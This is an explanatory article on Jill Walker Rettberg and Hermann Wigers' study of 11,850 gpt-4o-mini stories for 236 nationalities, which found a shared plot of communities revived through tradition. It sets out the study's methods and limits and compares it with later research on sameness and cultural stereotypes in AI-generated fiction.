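# Jill Walker Rettberg's Research on Sameness and Stereotypes in AI-Generated Stories

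## How the 11,850 stories were generated and analysed

Jill Walker Rettberg is a professor of digital culture at the University of Bergen in Norway and co-directs its Center for Digital Narrative. In January and February 2025, she and Hermann Wigers, a colleague at the centre, used a language model from the American company OpenAI to write 11,850 short stories, 50 for each of 236 countries and 50 with no nationality given. They wanted to know whether a model trained largely on Anglo-American text can produce stories that suit other cultures, or whether it repeats the same plots for every country. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), they report that most of the stories share one plot, in which a small community recovers through tradition, and that nationality appears mainly as stock symbols.

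A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a text with likely words. The instruction a user gives it is called a prompt. Models reproduce the patterns in their training text, including its prejudices. Researchers have mostly looked for representational bias, which is prejudice in how people and groups are depicted, for instance terrorists as Muslims or presidents as white men. Rettberg and Wigers looked instead for a preference for one kind of plot in any setting, which they call narrative bias or narrative standardisation. For example, a model could pick a fitting name and landscape for every country and still put every protagonist through the same events.

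Literary scholars have long separated a plot from the words that tell it. In 1928 the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp reduced folk tales to sequences of standard events and gave each event a symbol, such as β for a person leaving home. Programmers later wrote rules of this kind into story generators such as TALE-SPIN (1977). Language models have no such hand-written rules, so if their stories still follow one plot, the pattern must come from the training or the prompt.

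### The AI STORIES project

The study is part of AI STORIES, a five-year project (2024–2029) that Rettberg leads with an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research. In her grant proposal, *AI STORIES* (2023), Rettberg hypothesised that "narrative archetypes" in the training text shape what models write. She asks how they do so, and how far the archetypes of different cultures make a model culturally specific. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists planned case studies of Scandinavian, Australian and either Indian or Nigerian stories. The project has since chosen Indian stories for the third, according to the University of Bergen's *AI Stories* page.

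The proposal describes two ways to test the hypothesis. One is to train new models on a single kind of story, such as Norwegian folktales, and look for its structures in the output. The other is to prompt commercial models in many ways and work backwards from the output. The 2025 study uses the second method, which is cheaper but doesn't let researchers inspect the training text. OpenAI has not disclosed what text gpt-4o-mini was trained on, so the premise that it is mainly Anglo-American is based on what researchers know about older collections. In one of these, a filtered crawl of the web that Rettberg discusses in her blog post *Right now ChatGPT is multilingual but monocultural, but it's learning your values*, 51.3% of the pages were hosted on servers in the United States.

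Rettberg had explained why this worried her in a short essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology in January 2024, *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*. It opens with her search, in Norwegian, for instructions on installing a clothes dryer. Most of the results assumed a gas dryer, which Norwegians do not use, and she concluded that she was reading machine translations. Her more serious example is Thorbjørn Egner's *When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town*, a children's book and musical familiar to anyone who grew up in Norway or Denmark after the mid-1950s. Three robbers steal food because they are hungry and do not understand that people have to work. The townsfolk and a kind police officer reform them, and they later save the town from a fire. Rettberg argues that the story supports the Norwegian preference for rehabilitating criminals over punishing them, and she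 contrasts it with Disney films, whose villains come to a bad end. She fears that stories like Egner's will become hard to find if chatbots and search engines fill their answers with American narratives.

The essay does not measure that danger. The 11,850 stories are a first attempt to do so, but they can only show what a model writes, not what Norwegians continue to read to their children.

### Generating the stories

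Rettberg and Wigers generated the stories with gpt-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model that OpenAI released in July 2024. A script repeatedly sent it the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential {demonym} story", replacing {demonym} with a word for people or things from a country, such as "Norwegian" or "Angolan".

The prompt includes the odd word "potential" because, in early tests without it, the authors found that the model often summarised existing novels instead of inventing a story. (They date these tests to 2023 and attribute them to gpt-4o-mini, which did not yet exist, so either the year or the model must be wrong.) When they later tried dropping the word again, the stories usually came out in the language of the country, and they wanted English for easier analysis. Even with the word included, most of the French, German and Indonesian stories and many of the Danish ones are in those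 languages, while every Norwegian story is in English. The authors take the effect of "potential" as an example of how one word can unexpectedly change a model's output.

The researchers took Statistics Norway's list of 252 countries and territories, which includes Taiwan and Palestine, and matched it to a public list of demonyms. They excluded places without a demonym. Most of these are very small, like Bouvet Island, but they also include Réunion, which has several hundred thousand inhabitants. Each of the remaining 236 places got 50 stories, so Andorra counts as much as India in any total across the whole set.

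The script ran from 13 to 19 January 2025 and produced 11,800 stories. On 25 February the authors added 50 more from a prompt without a demonym, to see what kind of story the model writes by default. The collection totals almost 20 million words, the length of about 200 novels. Anyone can download it as *A dataset of 1500-word stories generated by gpt-4o-mini for 236 nationalities*, and the authors have also published their code.

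### Counting and reading

Rettberg and Wigers say that nobody has read all 11,850 stories. They began the analysis with two programs. One reduced English words to their dictionary forms, removed very common ones and counted the rest. The other counted noun phrases; the most frequent for Andorra was "whispering pines", with 68 uses in 50 stories. These counts work poorly for stories in other languages. For example, a French story that mentions a *cœur* adds nothing to the total for "heart". Rettberg and Wigers could merge the translations of that one word by hand, but not those of the whole vocabulary. They also tried a language-detection tool, but it labelled 1,663 different words as Welsh, most of which were English.

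They also had gpt-4o-mini name each story's main character and write a 50-word plot summary in English. They needed the summaries to score the stories for emotion, because the ready-made classifier they used, a program that sorts text into categories, could process only 300 to 400 words at a time. It labelled each summary as joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise, with a confidence score. It has no neutral category and was trained on single sentences from Twitter. The emotion scores therefore show how a classifier built for tweets labels summaries written by the same model that wrote the stories. Rettberg and Wigers acknowledge that they would have preferred a tool trained on stories and able to handle full texts. Little in the study depends on these scores, which they used mainly to find unusual-looking countries to examine more closely.

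The claim about plot comes from close reading, literary scholars' traditional method of interpreting individual texts in detail. Rettberg did most of this reading. She closely read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories, sampled those for many other countries, and asked colleagues from various countries to read stories about places they knew. The authors report that the same kinds of content kept recurring after about ten stories per country, which they took as a sign that further reading would add little.

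That stopping rule is reasonable for finding what is typical but can easily miss exceptions. If one in ten of a country's stories had a quite different plot, a reader of ten randomly chosen stories would miss that plot about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). This hardly matters for the four nationalities that Rettberg read closely, but those make up only 200 stories, under 2% of the collection.

### Limits of the design

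Rettberg and Wigers annotated the Norwegian stories by hand to draw a diagram of their common structure, but they did not do a coded count of plots, in which readers mark each story for a written list of plot elements and check how often they agree. They therefore have no percentage to support their statement that stories "overwhelmingly" follow one plot. The person who identified the plot had also proposed the hypothesis. Rettberg foresaw this problem in her proposal and suggested shuffling the output, automating the analysis or employing coders who do not know the project. The 2025 study reports none of these safeguards for its reading of plots. It is the first of several planned papers on the dataset, and because the stories are public, other researchers could do the count themselves.

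Rettberg and Wigers also did not collect human stories written to the same instruction, although they state that human authors are far more diverse and compare the Norwegian stories with well-known folktales. Fifty people asked for a "Norwegian story" might also write similar stories, though perhaps less so. Other researchers have since compared AI fiction with human fiction. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) ask whether narrative choices alone, such as how much characters act for themselves or whether events run out of order, can distinguish the two. Rettberg's colleague Jessica Witte compared the emotional arcs of the gpt-4o-mini stories with those of stories that people had posted to the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts before 2022. She found a clear difference in the endings, which Rettberg sums up in the title of a blog post, *AI-generated stories have longer endings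 than human stories*. However, the forum's writers were not responding to a request for a national story, so Witte's comparison cannot show whether people would produce more varied plots from the same prompt.

The wording of the prompt may also have influenced the stories. A request for a "Norwegian story" may well seem to call for something typically Norwegian, and heritage and village life are an obvious way to supply it. The design's best check on this is the 50 stories generated without a nationality. If they were also about small places and old customs, the nationality in the prompt could not be the cause, but if they weren't, much of the pattern might be the model's response to being asked for national character. The July 2025 version gives no separate results for these 50 stories.

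Rettberg and Wigers ask in their conclusion whether their prompt caused the similarity, but a single wording cannot answer that. A smaller dataset from Tampere University in Finland, *LLM-generated narrative responses to minimal story prompts*, does vary the wording. It contains 60 texts from four AI systems, produced with three prompts: a request for something "compelling", a plain request for a story, and a prompt without the word "story". The Bergen study has far more texts but only one model and, apart from the informal trials with "potential", one phrasing. The paper also does not give the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary between runs, although a low temperature would by itself make 50 stories more alike.

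### Short prompts and real users

People seldom ask a chatbot for fiction in a prompt as short as the seven-word one Rettberg and Wigers used. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined 573,453 English-language conversations that users of a free chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. About a third involved fiction. The median opening prompt in these was 103 words long, and users often supplied the characters, the setting and the main plot events, then revised their requests. One wrote 182 words about a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to prevent her parents' forced marriage, and asked for dozens of variants. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh conclude that researchers should test models with prompts as detailed as those of real users. They criticise studies of story quality and some of their own earlier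 work, and do not discuss Rettberg and Wigers, but the criticism plainly applies to that study too.

Their sample is also skewed, because the chatbot was hosted on a site for machine-learning developers and 2% of the fiction users accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user lowers the share of fiction from 34% to 7.1%. The median prompt may therefore reflect the habits of a few enthusiasts more than those of someone who asks once for a bedtime story.

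Rettberg and Wigers deliberately chose the short prompt to see what the model produces with as little human input as possible. They agree that it is a poor way to get good stories, and that writers get more interesting results by developing a text in conversation with a model. They call what they are looking for the model's synthetic imaginary, meaning the overall picture of a place or people that its outputs form, which may not match that of any human community. As a precedent, they cite a 2024 study in which Tao and colleagues used minimal prompts to find the values that OpenAI's models express by default. Those values were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

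The reply works for the question they asked, but it doesn't support conclusions about the fiction that people actually get from chatbots, since a user who dictates the plot leaves little room for the model's default plot. A default can still matter wherever the user leaves something open, as even long prompts do, and endings seem a likely place. The most prolific user in Gupta and colleagues' sample repeatedly broke off a scene mid-sentence, with a character in labour at school and nobody able to find a phone. In the example they print, GPT-3.5 wrote a continuation in which the phone is found, paramedics arrive and a healthy baby is born.

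### Publication and peer review

The paper appeared on 29 July 2025 in Open Research Europe, which publishes articles before peer review and later posts the reviewers' reports alongside them. The preprint record still lists the paper as awaiting peer review and shows only one version. The University of Bergen now lists it under 2026 but gives the identifier for version 1, so the change of year is no evidence that Rettberg and Wigers have altered the analysis or added the missing results for the stories without a nationality.

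## The plot that most of the stories share

The plot that Rettberg and Wigers describe has four steps. The protagonist, usually a woman or girl, lives in a small town or village or returns to one from the city. She learns of a threat to the place. She brings the inhabitants together around their heritage, often by organising a festival, and the community recovers. The threat and the scenery vary by country:

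| Step | American stories | Norwegian stories | A Ghanaian story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | A woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in a big city | A girl lives in a village by a fjord or mountain, or has just returned to it | The elders of a village have grown weary |
| Threat | People are leaving, the town neglects its history, there is a drought, or a developer wants to demolish old buildings | A forest spirit warns of developers, extreme weather or an imbalance between people and nature | The young care about smartphones and the city and have forgotten the traditions |
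| Remedy | She organises a community event | She organises the community or comes to terms with herself | The protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone traditional dances |
| Ending | The town revives and she stays | The village becomes a model of sustainability, unity or courage | The village revives |

Most of the 50 American stories follow this outline, and the variations are small. The protagonist may be a child, a man or a grandmother. Instead of holding a festival, the protagonist may collect people's stories, start a community garden or turn the abandoned railway station into a meeting place. Protagonists who stay give up their busy city lives to work as artists, writers or community organisers.

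European stories often add supernatural elements, which the American ones lack. The Norwegian heroine, usually called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin, goes into the forest because of her grandmother's tale or an old family map or diary, and meets its guardian spirit. Some stories then put her through trials that remind Rettberg and Wigers of video games. But in most of them she ends up organising her neighbours, as the American heroine does.

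The clearest exceptions are some of the Indian stories, in which the protagonist wants to leave the village for an education, not to heal it. Rettberg and Wigers add that in many of these she later comes back, which they see as a return to the default plot. That is debatable, because she has still wanted something that the American heroine never wants. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), a follow-up study of Indian oral traditions, points out that Rettberg and Wigers give only two examples from India, so readers can't tell how many of the 50 Indian stories depart from the pattern. Some Palestinian stories depart from it in a different way, by leaving the conflict unresolved.

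### What "stability over change" means

A village in decline at the start of a story is thriving at the end because the protagonist has undone an earlier change, such as the loss of a custom or the departure of the young. Rettberg and Wigers call this a preference for stability because the solution always lies in the past and so little is at stake. The conflicts are minor enough for a festival or a round of storytelling to settle, and serious ones such as war stay in the background. There is almost no romance. The most frequent word in the collection is "heart", closely followed by "story", "feel", "spirit" and "village".

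Many human stories, including most detective fiction, also begin with a disturbance and end with order restored. The generated plot differs in that heritage restores the order and is hardly ever the problem. A story in which the heroine is right to escape old customs that trap her would break the pattern. The Indian stories about leaving for an education come closest.

Rettberg and Wigers also write that the stories have "no character development", which seems too strong. An American heroine who abandons her career has changed her life, and some of the Norwegian heroines solve their problem by coming to terms with themselves. More accurately, the characters develop in one direction, towards accepting the place they came from.

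### Repeated titles and last trains

Titles can be counted more reliably than the plot because they don't need interpretation. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning with "The Last Train". Fourteen of these are "The Last Train Home" and two are "The Last Train to Maplewood". Six more name other small towns, such as Harmony and Hollow Creek, and one is "The Last Train West". Other American titles include "The Last Letter", "The Last Harvest" and "The Last Stop".

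The Norwegian titles are even more repetitive. Twenty of the 50 stories are titled "The Whispering Pines", and 33 titles contain the word "Whispering". Adding those with "Whisper", "Whispers", "Secret" or "Echo" brings the total to 41.

Rettberg and Wigers do not calculate how often two stories would share a title, but we can do so from their counts. If someone draws two of the 50 Norwegian stories at random, the probability that both are called "The Whispering Pines" is (20 × 19)/(50 × 49), or about 16%. The probability that two American stories are both called "The Last Train Home" is (14 × 13)/(50 × 49), or about 7%.

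These figures show that the model repeats itself within a country, but not that it tells the same story in different countries, since no American title contains "whisper", "secret" or "echo". The evidence for a plot common to all countries comes from the close reading.

The trains fit that reading. "Train" is the fifth most frequent word in the American stories. Either the town still has a station, where people catch trains to the big city, or the trains stopped long ago and the empty station stands for the town's decline. Newcomers arrive by bus. In one exception, the protagonist restores the station and runs an old steam train that brings neighbouring towns together.

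Rettberg and Wigers contrast this with the train's earlier role in American literature, where it often stood for technological progress. In African American writing, it could offer a way to freedom but was also a place of segregation. In *The Machine in the Garden* (1964), Leo Marx described the train as machinery intruding on a peaceful countryside. (The paper attributes the book to Lewis Mumford in its text but cites Marx.) In the generated stories, the train is instead part of what the small town has lost.

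### Comparison with human plots

To show that the Norwegian stories don't follow a typical Norwegian plot, Rettberg and Wigers compare them with the country's best-known folktales. Their hero, Askeladden (the "Ash Lad"), leaves an oppressive family to seek his fortune. He defeats his opponents with simple tricks and wins the princess and half the kingdom. He never considers going home and doesn't organise a festival, so the outline of his story is almost the opposite of the generated plot.

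The contrast makes it unlikely that the model took its plot from these tales. It is weaker evidence about Norwegian storytelling in general, because Askeladden is one hero in one old genre and the generated stories mostly have modern settings. Egner's book about Cardamom Town, Rettberg's earlier example, is much closer to the generated stories, although nobody in it returns from the city or revives a tradition. A sample of recent Norwegian short stories would be a better basis for comparison than either the tales or Egner's book.

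Rettberg and Wigers find that the American stories closely resemble the films of Hallmark, an American television network known for sentimental romances. They cite a New York Times analysis of 424 films, 40% of which had the protagonist return to the small town where she grew up. They describe all 424 as Hallmark films, but according to FlowingData, a data visualisation website, the analysis covered holiday films that Hallmark and another network, Lifetime, had released since 2017.

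This example weakens the claim that human stories are far more varied, as Rettberg and Wigers partly concede. People who write to a commercial formula can be very repetitive without AI. The claim can therefore only be about human writing as a whole, which includes Hallmark films but also many stories that are nothing like them.

Most of the model's American stories involve a return, compared with only 40% of Hallmark films, but without a count of the plots, nobody can say whether the model is more uniform than Hallmark. The generated stories also leave out love, a basic part of the films, which FlowingData sums up as being about a woman who feels lost and finds "her way and love".

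FlowingData also notes that the films look identical from a distance, like most entertainment, but differ up close, where a couple may have to save a candy shop instead of a bakery. How similar stories seem depends on how abstractly one describes them. Rettberg and Wigers count a forest spirit's warning and a developer's demolition plan as versions of the same step. That is reasonable, but a reader who considered the spirit essential would find more than one plot in the collection.

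The more important difference may be that viewers choose a Hallmark film because they want that kind of story, whereas the Bergen prompt specified only a nationality and a length. The model still used much the same formula for country after country.

### Do other models repeat themselves?

Later studies have found that stories by models newer than gpt-4o-mini are much more alike than stories by human writers. But these studies measure similarity of any kind, so the models' stories may be alike in ways that don't involve small towns or tradition.

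In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) used 44 prompts from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. For each prompt, they took two human stories of 200 to 300 words. To keep the second writer from reacting to the first, they chose stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. They had ten models write two stories each from the same prompts. The models ranged from leading systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to small open ones.

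They measured similarity by having a judge read a reference story and two others, then decide which of the two was closer to it in narrative. If authorship made no difference, each candidate would win half the time. Annotators in India and Nigeria judged 100 such sets. When the reference was by one model and the candidates were by a human and a different model, the annotators picked the other model's story 91.1% of the time. Two stories by one model might be alike only because they share an author, as two stories by one person might, but these stories came from different models.

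One hundred sets are too few to compare individual models, so Thennal D K and Hatzel automated the judging for a further 53,240. They used GPT-5 to reduce each story to its themes, actions and outcomes, and a second program to measure how similar these were. The method agreed with the human annotators 82% of the time. When the reference story was a model's, the human candidate was judged closer only 9.2% to 16.8% of the time, depending on the model. Even when a person had written the reference, the other human story was judged closer only 30.8% of the time, so a human story was usually closer to a model's version of the same prompt than to another person's.

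That last result can be explained by analogy with a circle, whose centre is closer to most points in the circle than those points are to one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that leading models write a kind of average story, which resembles many human stories but lacks their variety. They find the effect strongest in the most capable models. In a separate comparison limited to leading models, which counted only the most confident verdicts from GPT-5 as the judge, the other human story won 6.8% of the time. Against the small OLMo models, it won 50% of the time.

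The human sample may exaggerate the gap somewhat. Every story in it had at least 100 upvotes, and the forum's readers may favor unexpected responses to a prompt. A random selection of amateur stories could be less varied.

### Training stages and attempted remedies

Three of the ten models were successive versions of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. This let Thennal D K and Hatzel study the effect of post-training, the later training on chosen examples, ratings and rewards that makes a model helpful. The version trained only on example answers repeated itself less than any of the other nine models. The two later versions, trained further on people's or programs' preferences between answers and then on rewards, wrote stories that were more alike. The comparison can't show how much of the sameness existed before post-training, because the model could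 not write coherent stories at that stage and was left out.

Thennal D K and Hatzel also tried to make the stories more varied. In one test, they had the models take turns, gave each one all the stories by the models before it, and told it to write something as different as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but the stories remained much closer to one another than to human ones.

They had little more success when they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 and varied top-P, which sets how many of the less likely words a model may choose from. Top-P had no consistent effect, and a higher temperature clearly helped only the OLMo version that had learned from example answers alone. Since gpt-4o-mini was also later trained with rewards, a different temperature might not have made the Bergen stories much more varied. But this evidence comes from a much smaller family of models, and nobody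 has tried changing the temperature with the Bergen prompt.

### Tidy plots in longer stories

Stories of 200 to 300 words leave little room for a plot. In StoryScope, Russell and colleagues examined stories averaging 4,753 words. They took 10,272 published short stories, used a model to write a prompt that could have led to each, and gave the prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The originals and the generated stories totaled 61,608. Another model then answered up to 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time or whether the hero's choices bring about the ending.

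A classifier that ignored style and used only the 257 questions about narrative could tell human from AI stories with a score of 93.2%. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to both groups, although there were five times as many AI stories.) Several of the differences recall the Bergen stories:

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the ending | 69% | 46% |
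| The ending rests on inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

The human stories also varied more. Russell and colleagues measured how unusual each story's combination of features was, and the human version was the most unusual of the six 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The study's design may explain part of this difference, because the human authors wrote whatever they liked without a prompt, while the models all worked from the same short description of somebody else's story. Thennal D K and Hatzel compared human and model stories written from the same prompts and also found more variation in the human ones.

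In a smaller comparison, *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis on Social Structures* maps the friendly and hostile relationships between characters in more than 1,200 stories written by people and by four models, including gpt-4o-mini. Russell and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI fiction has simpler social structures.

### Is it the same plot?

None of this shows that newer models share gpt-4o-mini's tendency to favor small towns and tradition, because both large studies gave the models a premise. A story prompted by a premise about a haunted spaceship will not open with a woman returning to Maplewood, whatever the model would have written without instructions.

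StoryScope suggests that models can be predictable in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the tidiest endings of the five models but also the bleakest settings, with 88% of its stories labelled bleak and oppressive, far from the village festivals of the Bergen stories. Claude's stories escalated least and favoured quiet endings, which is more like the Bergen pattern. GPT-5.4 often used gossip to move the plot along and left reconciliations ambiguous.

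A better test would leave the setting and the ending open. Raipola, Mäkelä and colleagues, who created the Tampere dataset, came close to this in November 2025. They asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1), Grok, DeepSeek and Copilot for about 250 words on a single event, "Someone makes a mistake". They chose a mistake because it disturbs the situation without determining who is involved, what is at stake or how things turn out. They kept every text and the planning notes that DeepSeek wrote before its answers.

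If the models tended to resolve the mistake through a community's traditions, that would be good evidence that the Bergen plot is widespread. The dataset's description explains the design but doesn't report what the stories contain. The texts are public, and one person could read them in an afternoon. However, at 250 words, the stories may be too short to include a return, a threat and a festival.

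The most direct test would be to repeat the 236-country experiment with a newer model. Rettberg's project page lists no such repeat among its selected publications, and the only story dataset there is the one from gpt-4o-mini. Anne Sigrid Refsum, a postdoctoral fellow on the project, has compared AI versions of a traditional folktale with older variants, according to the *Review Reports* (2025) on her article. Requesting a known tale can show how a model alters a plot, but not which plot it would use when the prompt doesn't specify one. *Which India Survives Translation?* is closer to the original question because it examines whether the standard plot persists when a prompt names a particular Indian oral tradition instead of just "Indian".

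## How the stories represent nations and conflicts

If the stories for most countries share the same plot, only the details can indicate nationality. Rettberg and Wigers conclude from those details that the model portrays most countries from an outsider's perspective, through a few well-known symbols.

### Reading the word counts

For each of the twenty most frequent words, they plotted how often it occurs in each country's 50 stories. A value of 400 means an average of eight uses per story, or about one every 190 words in a 1,500-word story. "Heart", the most frequent word overall, varies little between countries. Excluding outliers, it appears 230 to 350 times, or about five to seven times per story, even in the quarter of countries where it is least common. French Polynesia's stories use it slightly more than any other country's.

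The frequency of "village", "villager", "spirit" and "tree" varies widely by country. "Village" appears most often in the Malawian stories, while the American ones rarely contain any of the four words because they take place in "small towns" and have no supernatural elements. "Feel" is common in every country's stories but most common in the American ones.

The low counts are less reliable than the high ones because the program missed words in languages other than English. An average also doesn't show how the uses are spread, since a total of 400 could mean eight in every story or 40 in each of ten stories. The counts are more useful for spotting countries with unusual stories, such as Palestine, whose stories use "tree" and "stand" exceptionally often.

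### Fjords, pines and Freya

The Norwegian stories are full of mountains and fjords. Norway has both, and the criticism that the stories take an outsider's view concerns what the model associates with fjords. A language model learns which words tend to occur together. Rettberg and Wigers argue that a model trained mostly on American text will probably associate "fjord" with cruises and Disney's *Frozen*. A model trained on a local newspaper from a fjord town might associate the word with ferries, bridges and fishing instead. This is an illustration rather than a finding, because they could not inspect the model's associations and do not report a story that mentions *Frozen* or a cruise.

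They do take two other examples from the stories. They say that deep forests of towering pines seldom grow beside fjords and that Freya, one of the model's usual heroines, is "a very rare name in contemporary Norway". They give no figures for the name, and the 2017 list from Statistics Norway (2018) shows only that it was not among the ten most popular names for newborn girls. Ingrid, another of the usual heroines, was tenth, so the model's names are not all out of date. In Denmark, Freja became popular in the 1990s and peaked in 2005, according to the University of Copenhagen's page *Freja*, and 138 Danish girls were given the name with the spelling Freya in 2009. The model may be mixing up Norway and Denmark.

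The "whispering pines" in the Norwegian stories may be a stock phrase that the model uses for many places, rather than a false idea of Norway. The phrase is just as typical of the Andorran stories, and other researchers have found that words such as "whisper" are overused in AI-generated poetry.

The American stories have clichés too, but not the ones a foreigner might expect. They have harvest festivals and idyllic small towns, usually in the Midwest, but no Statue of Liberty or American Dream. Rettberg and Wigers think these stories come closer to how Americans see themselves because so much of the training text is American. They also compare the outsider's view to that of the "extroverted African novel", a term for novels that African authors write more for readers abroad than for other Africans.

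### Palestinian and Israeli stories

Olive trees are the central symbol in both the Palestinian and the Israeli stories, but they appear more often in the Palestinian ones. To compare how the stories treat conflict, Rettberg and Wigers drew word trees, which are diagrams of the words that follow a chosen word. In the Palestinian stories, "stand" appears in phrases such as "stand together", "stand firm", "stand against" and "stand in solidarity with". In the Norwegian ones, it mostly describes where someone is standing, although a few characters stand against a coming storm or darkness. "Fight" is also common in the Palestinian stories, but the characters fight for justice, their home or their land, and the stories avoid direct combat.

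The words "attack", "gun" and "kill" do not appear in the Palestinian stories, and "war" is rare. (Rettberg and Wigers also list "refugee" as absent but then describe a story with a refugee camp.) In one story that never uses the word "war", Amal and her grandmother are picking olives when an Israeli patrol arrives, and they see soldiers with raised batons advance on a group of young men. The villagers respond with peaceful marches, then plant olive trees and hold a festival. The soldiers return with rifles, and the story ends with the conflict unresolved.

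The story with the refugee camp ends more happily. Soldiers drive the villagers out, and the heroine, Amina, organises meetings, which a journalist hears about. The community also paints murals. After years of protests around the world, a peace agreement lets the villagers return home. Rettberg and Wigers write that none of the stories shows the conflict ending completely, but this one comes close.

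In most of the Israeli stories, the protagonist has one Jewish and one Arab parent or befriends an Arab neighbour. War stays in the background. The word "war" often refers to the Second World War or the war of 1948, or occurs in a metaphor such as an inner "tug-of-war". The opponents are vague or private figures, such as masked individuals who try to destroy an artwork about peace or a developer who wants to replace an olive grove with hotels. Hostile neighbours usually change their minds after a festival, a community artwork or an evening of stories about each other's lives and heritage. The shared plot reduces war to a local quarrel that a community organiser can settle.

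Rettberg and Wigers do not say how many stories in either set include soldiers, a war or an opponent from the other side. Rettberg's "rare" and "often" are impressions from reading 100 stories.

They interpret the difference politically, arguing that the Israeli stories sanitise the war by blaming individuals for a systemic conflict, while the Palestinian ones are full of hope "cancelled out by passivity". They suspect that OpenAI's filtering of violent content contributed. Their examples show a difference, but readers could disagree about whom it favours. A Palestinian reader might object that the Israeli stories leave out the occupation. Those stories also present Arabs as friends and never mention Hamas, while soldiers represent Israel in the Palestinian stories, and an Israeli reader might object to that contrast.

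### What local readers object to

Rettberg and Wigers do not report what their colleagues thought of the stories about countries they knew, but in *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked people in India to judge stories about their own regions. They first collected comments on GPT-4's stories from 24 people and sorted the complaints into seven types, including cultural inaccuracies, clichés, factual errors and mistakes in language or logic. Then 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages marked these problems in 540 stories by six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each annotator read five stories set in a place they knew well, some in English and some in their own language.

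The annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories and an average of 5.4 per story. Many of the first group's comments are consistent with the idea that the stories take an outsider's view. One reader objected to the description of filter coffee as "a staple in every South Indian household", since many people there prefer tea. Another couldn't see why a story kept mentioning jasmine. A third said, "I would say the writer is not from India."

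The 88% figure overstates the cultural problem because it also counts spelling mistakes and plot holes. English stories averaged only 0.8 cultural inaccuracies each, not counting clichés and oversimplifications. Only one person, trained in what to look for, judged each story. Nobody judged human-written stories for comparison, and readers might also have objected to stories by local authors.

Readers rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories 4.1 out of 5 on average for relatability, compared with 2.7 for those by Aya, a smaller model designed to be multicultural. Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story, but it also included the fewest foods, customs and other culturally specific items, which may partly explain its low error count.

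A lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause of the errors. Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotators' corrections into 1,683 questions, such as where in Manipur a certain statue stands. On average, the models correctly answered 77% of the English questions and 60% of those in Indian languages. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 76% of the English questions based on errors in its own stories, so it often had the information but didn't use it when writing.

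TALES tells us little about plot, because its prompts supplied much of it. One prompt was for a story about a teenager who feels disconnected from their cultural roots until a school project about a local hero changes something. This is close to the plot that gpt-4o-mini produced on its own in the Bergen study.

### Does the plot change with the details?

In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a story changes with the nationality. They distinguish two ways of adapting a story. In templated localization, only details such as names and foods change. For example, Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago, Biren buys a samosa in Bangalore, and each returns the extra change he was given. In holistic localization, the events and values change as well.

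The researchers had five models, including gpt-4o-mini, write children's stories on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote 120,625 stories, all in English. A classifier trained on gpt-4o-mini's stories could identify the nationality almost perfectly, with a score of 0.968 out of 1. They then hid the words most strongly associated with each nationality. After they hid the top 11% of the vocabulary, the classifier did no better than guessing. For the other models, the figure was between 9% and 17%.

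Bhatt and colleagues also measured how many four-word sequences the stories shared, because a classifier may fail to tell stories apart even when they are not alike. With the national words hidden, gpt-4o-mini's stories for different nationalities overlapped 83% as much as its stories for the same nationality, up from 74% with those words visible. The phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a locally typical name, occurred in stories for all 193 nationalities.

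This supports Rettberg and Wigers's claim that nationality mostly affects surface details, with the same model and a far larger sample. It also partly answers the objection that asking for a "Norwegian story" invites clichés, because these prompts described the child as Norwegian, not the story. But such prompts also give the model less reason to change the plot, since a Norwegian child can enjoy a story about honesty that has nothing to do with Norway.

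The overlap was also small in absolute terms. Even with the national words hidden, two gpt-4o-mini stories on the same topic for different nationalities shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences, so they were not the same text with different national words inserted. The method detects stock phrases, so it would miss the similarity between two stories that tell the same events in different words.

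Bhatt and colleagues also checked the national words against an existing collection of stereotypes. Very few of the words that mark a nationality are in the collection. In gpt-4o-mini's stories, Australia had the highest share of matches, at just under 2%. For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the matching words were offensive on average. The ten highest averages are all whole numbers or thirds, as they would be if three people had rated one stereotype, so some of the averages may depend on a single word.

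*Which India Survives Translation?* examines 54 short texts that Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote in three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, whose hero protects cattle; classical Tamil poetry about love and war; and Bengali folk tales. A program scored how close each text was in meaning to English translations of the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical.

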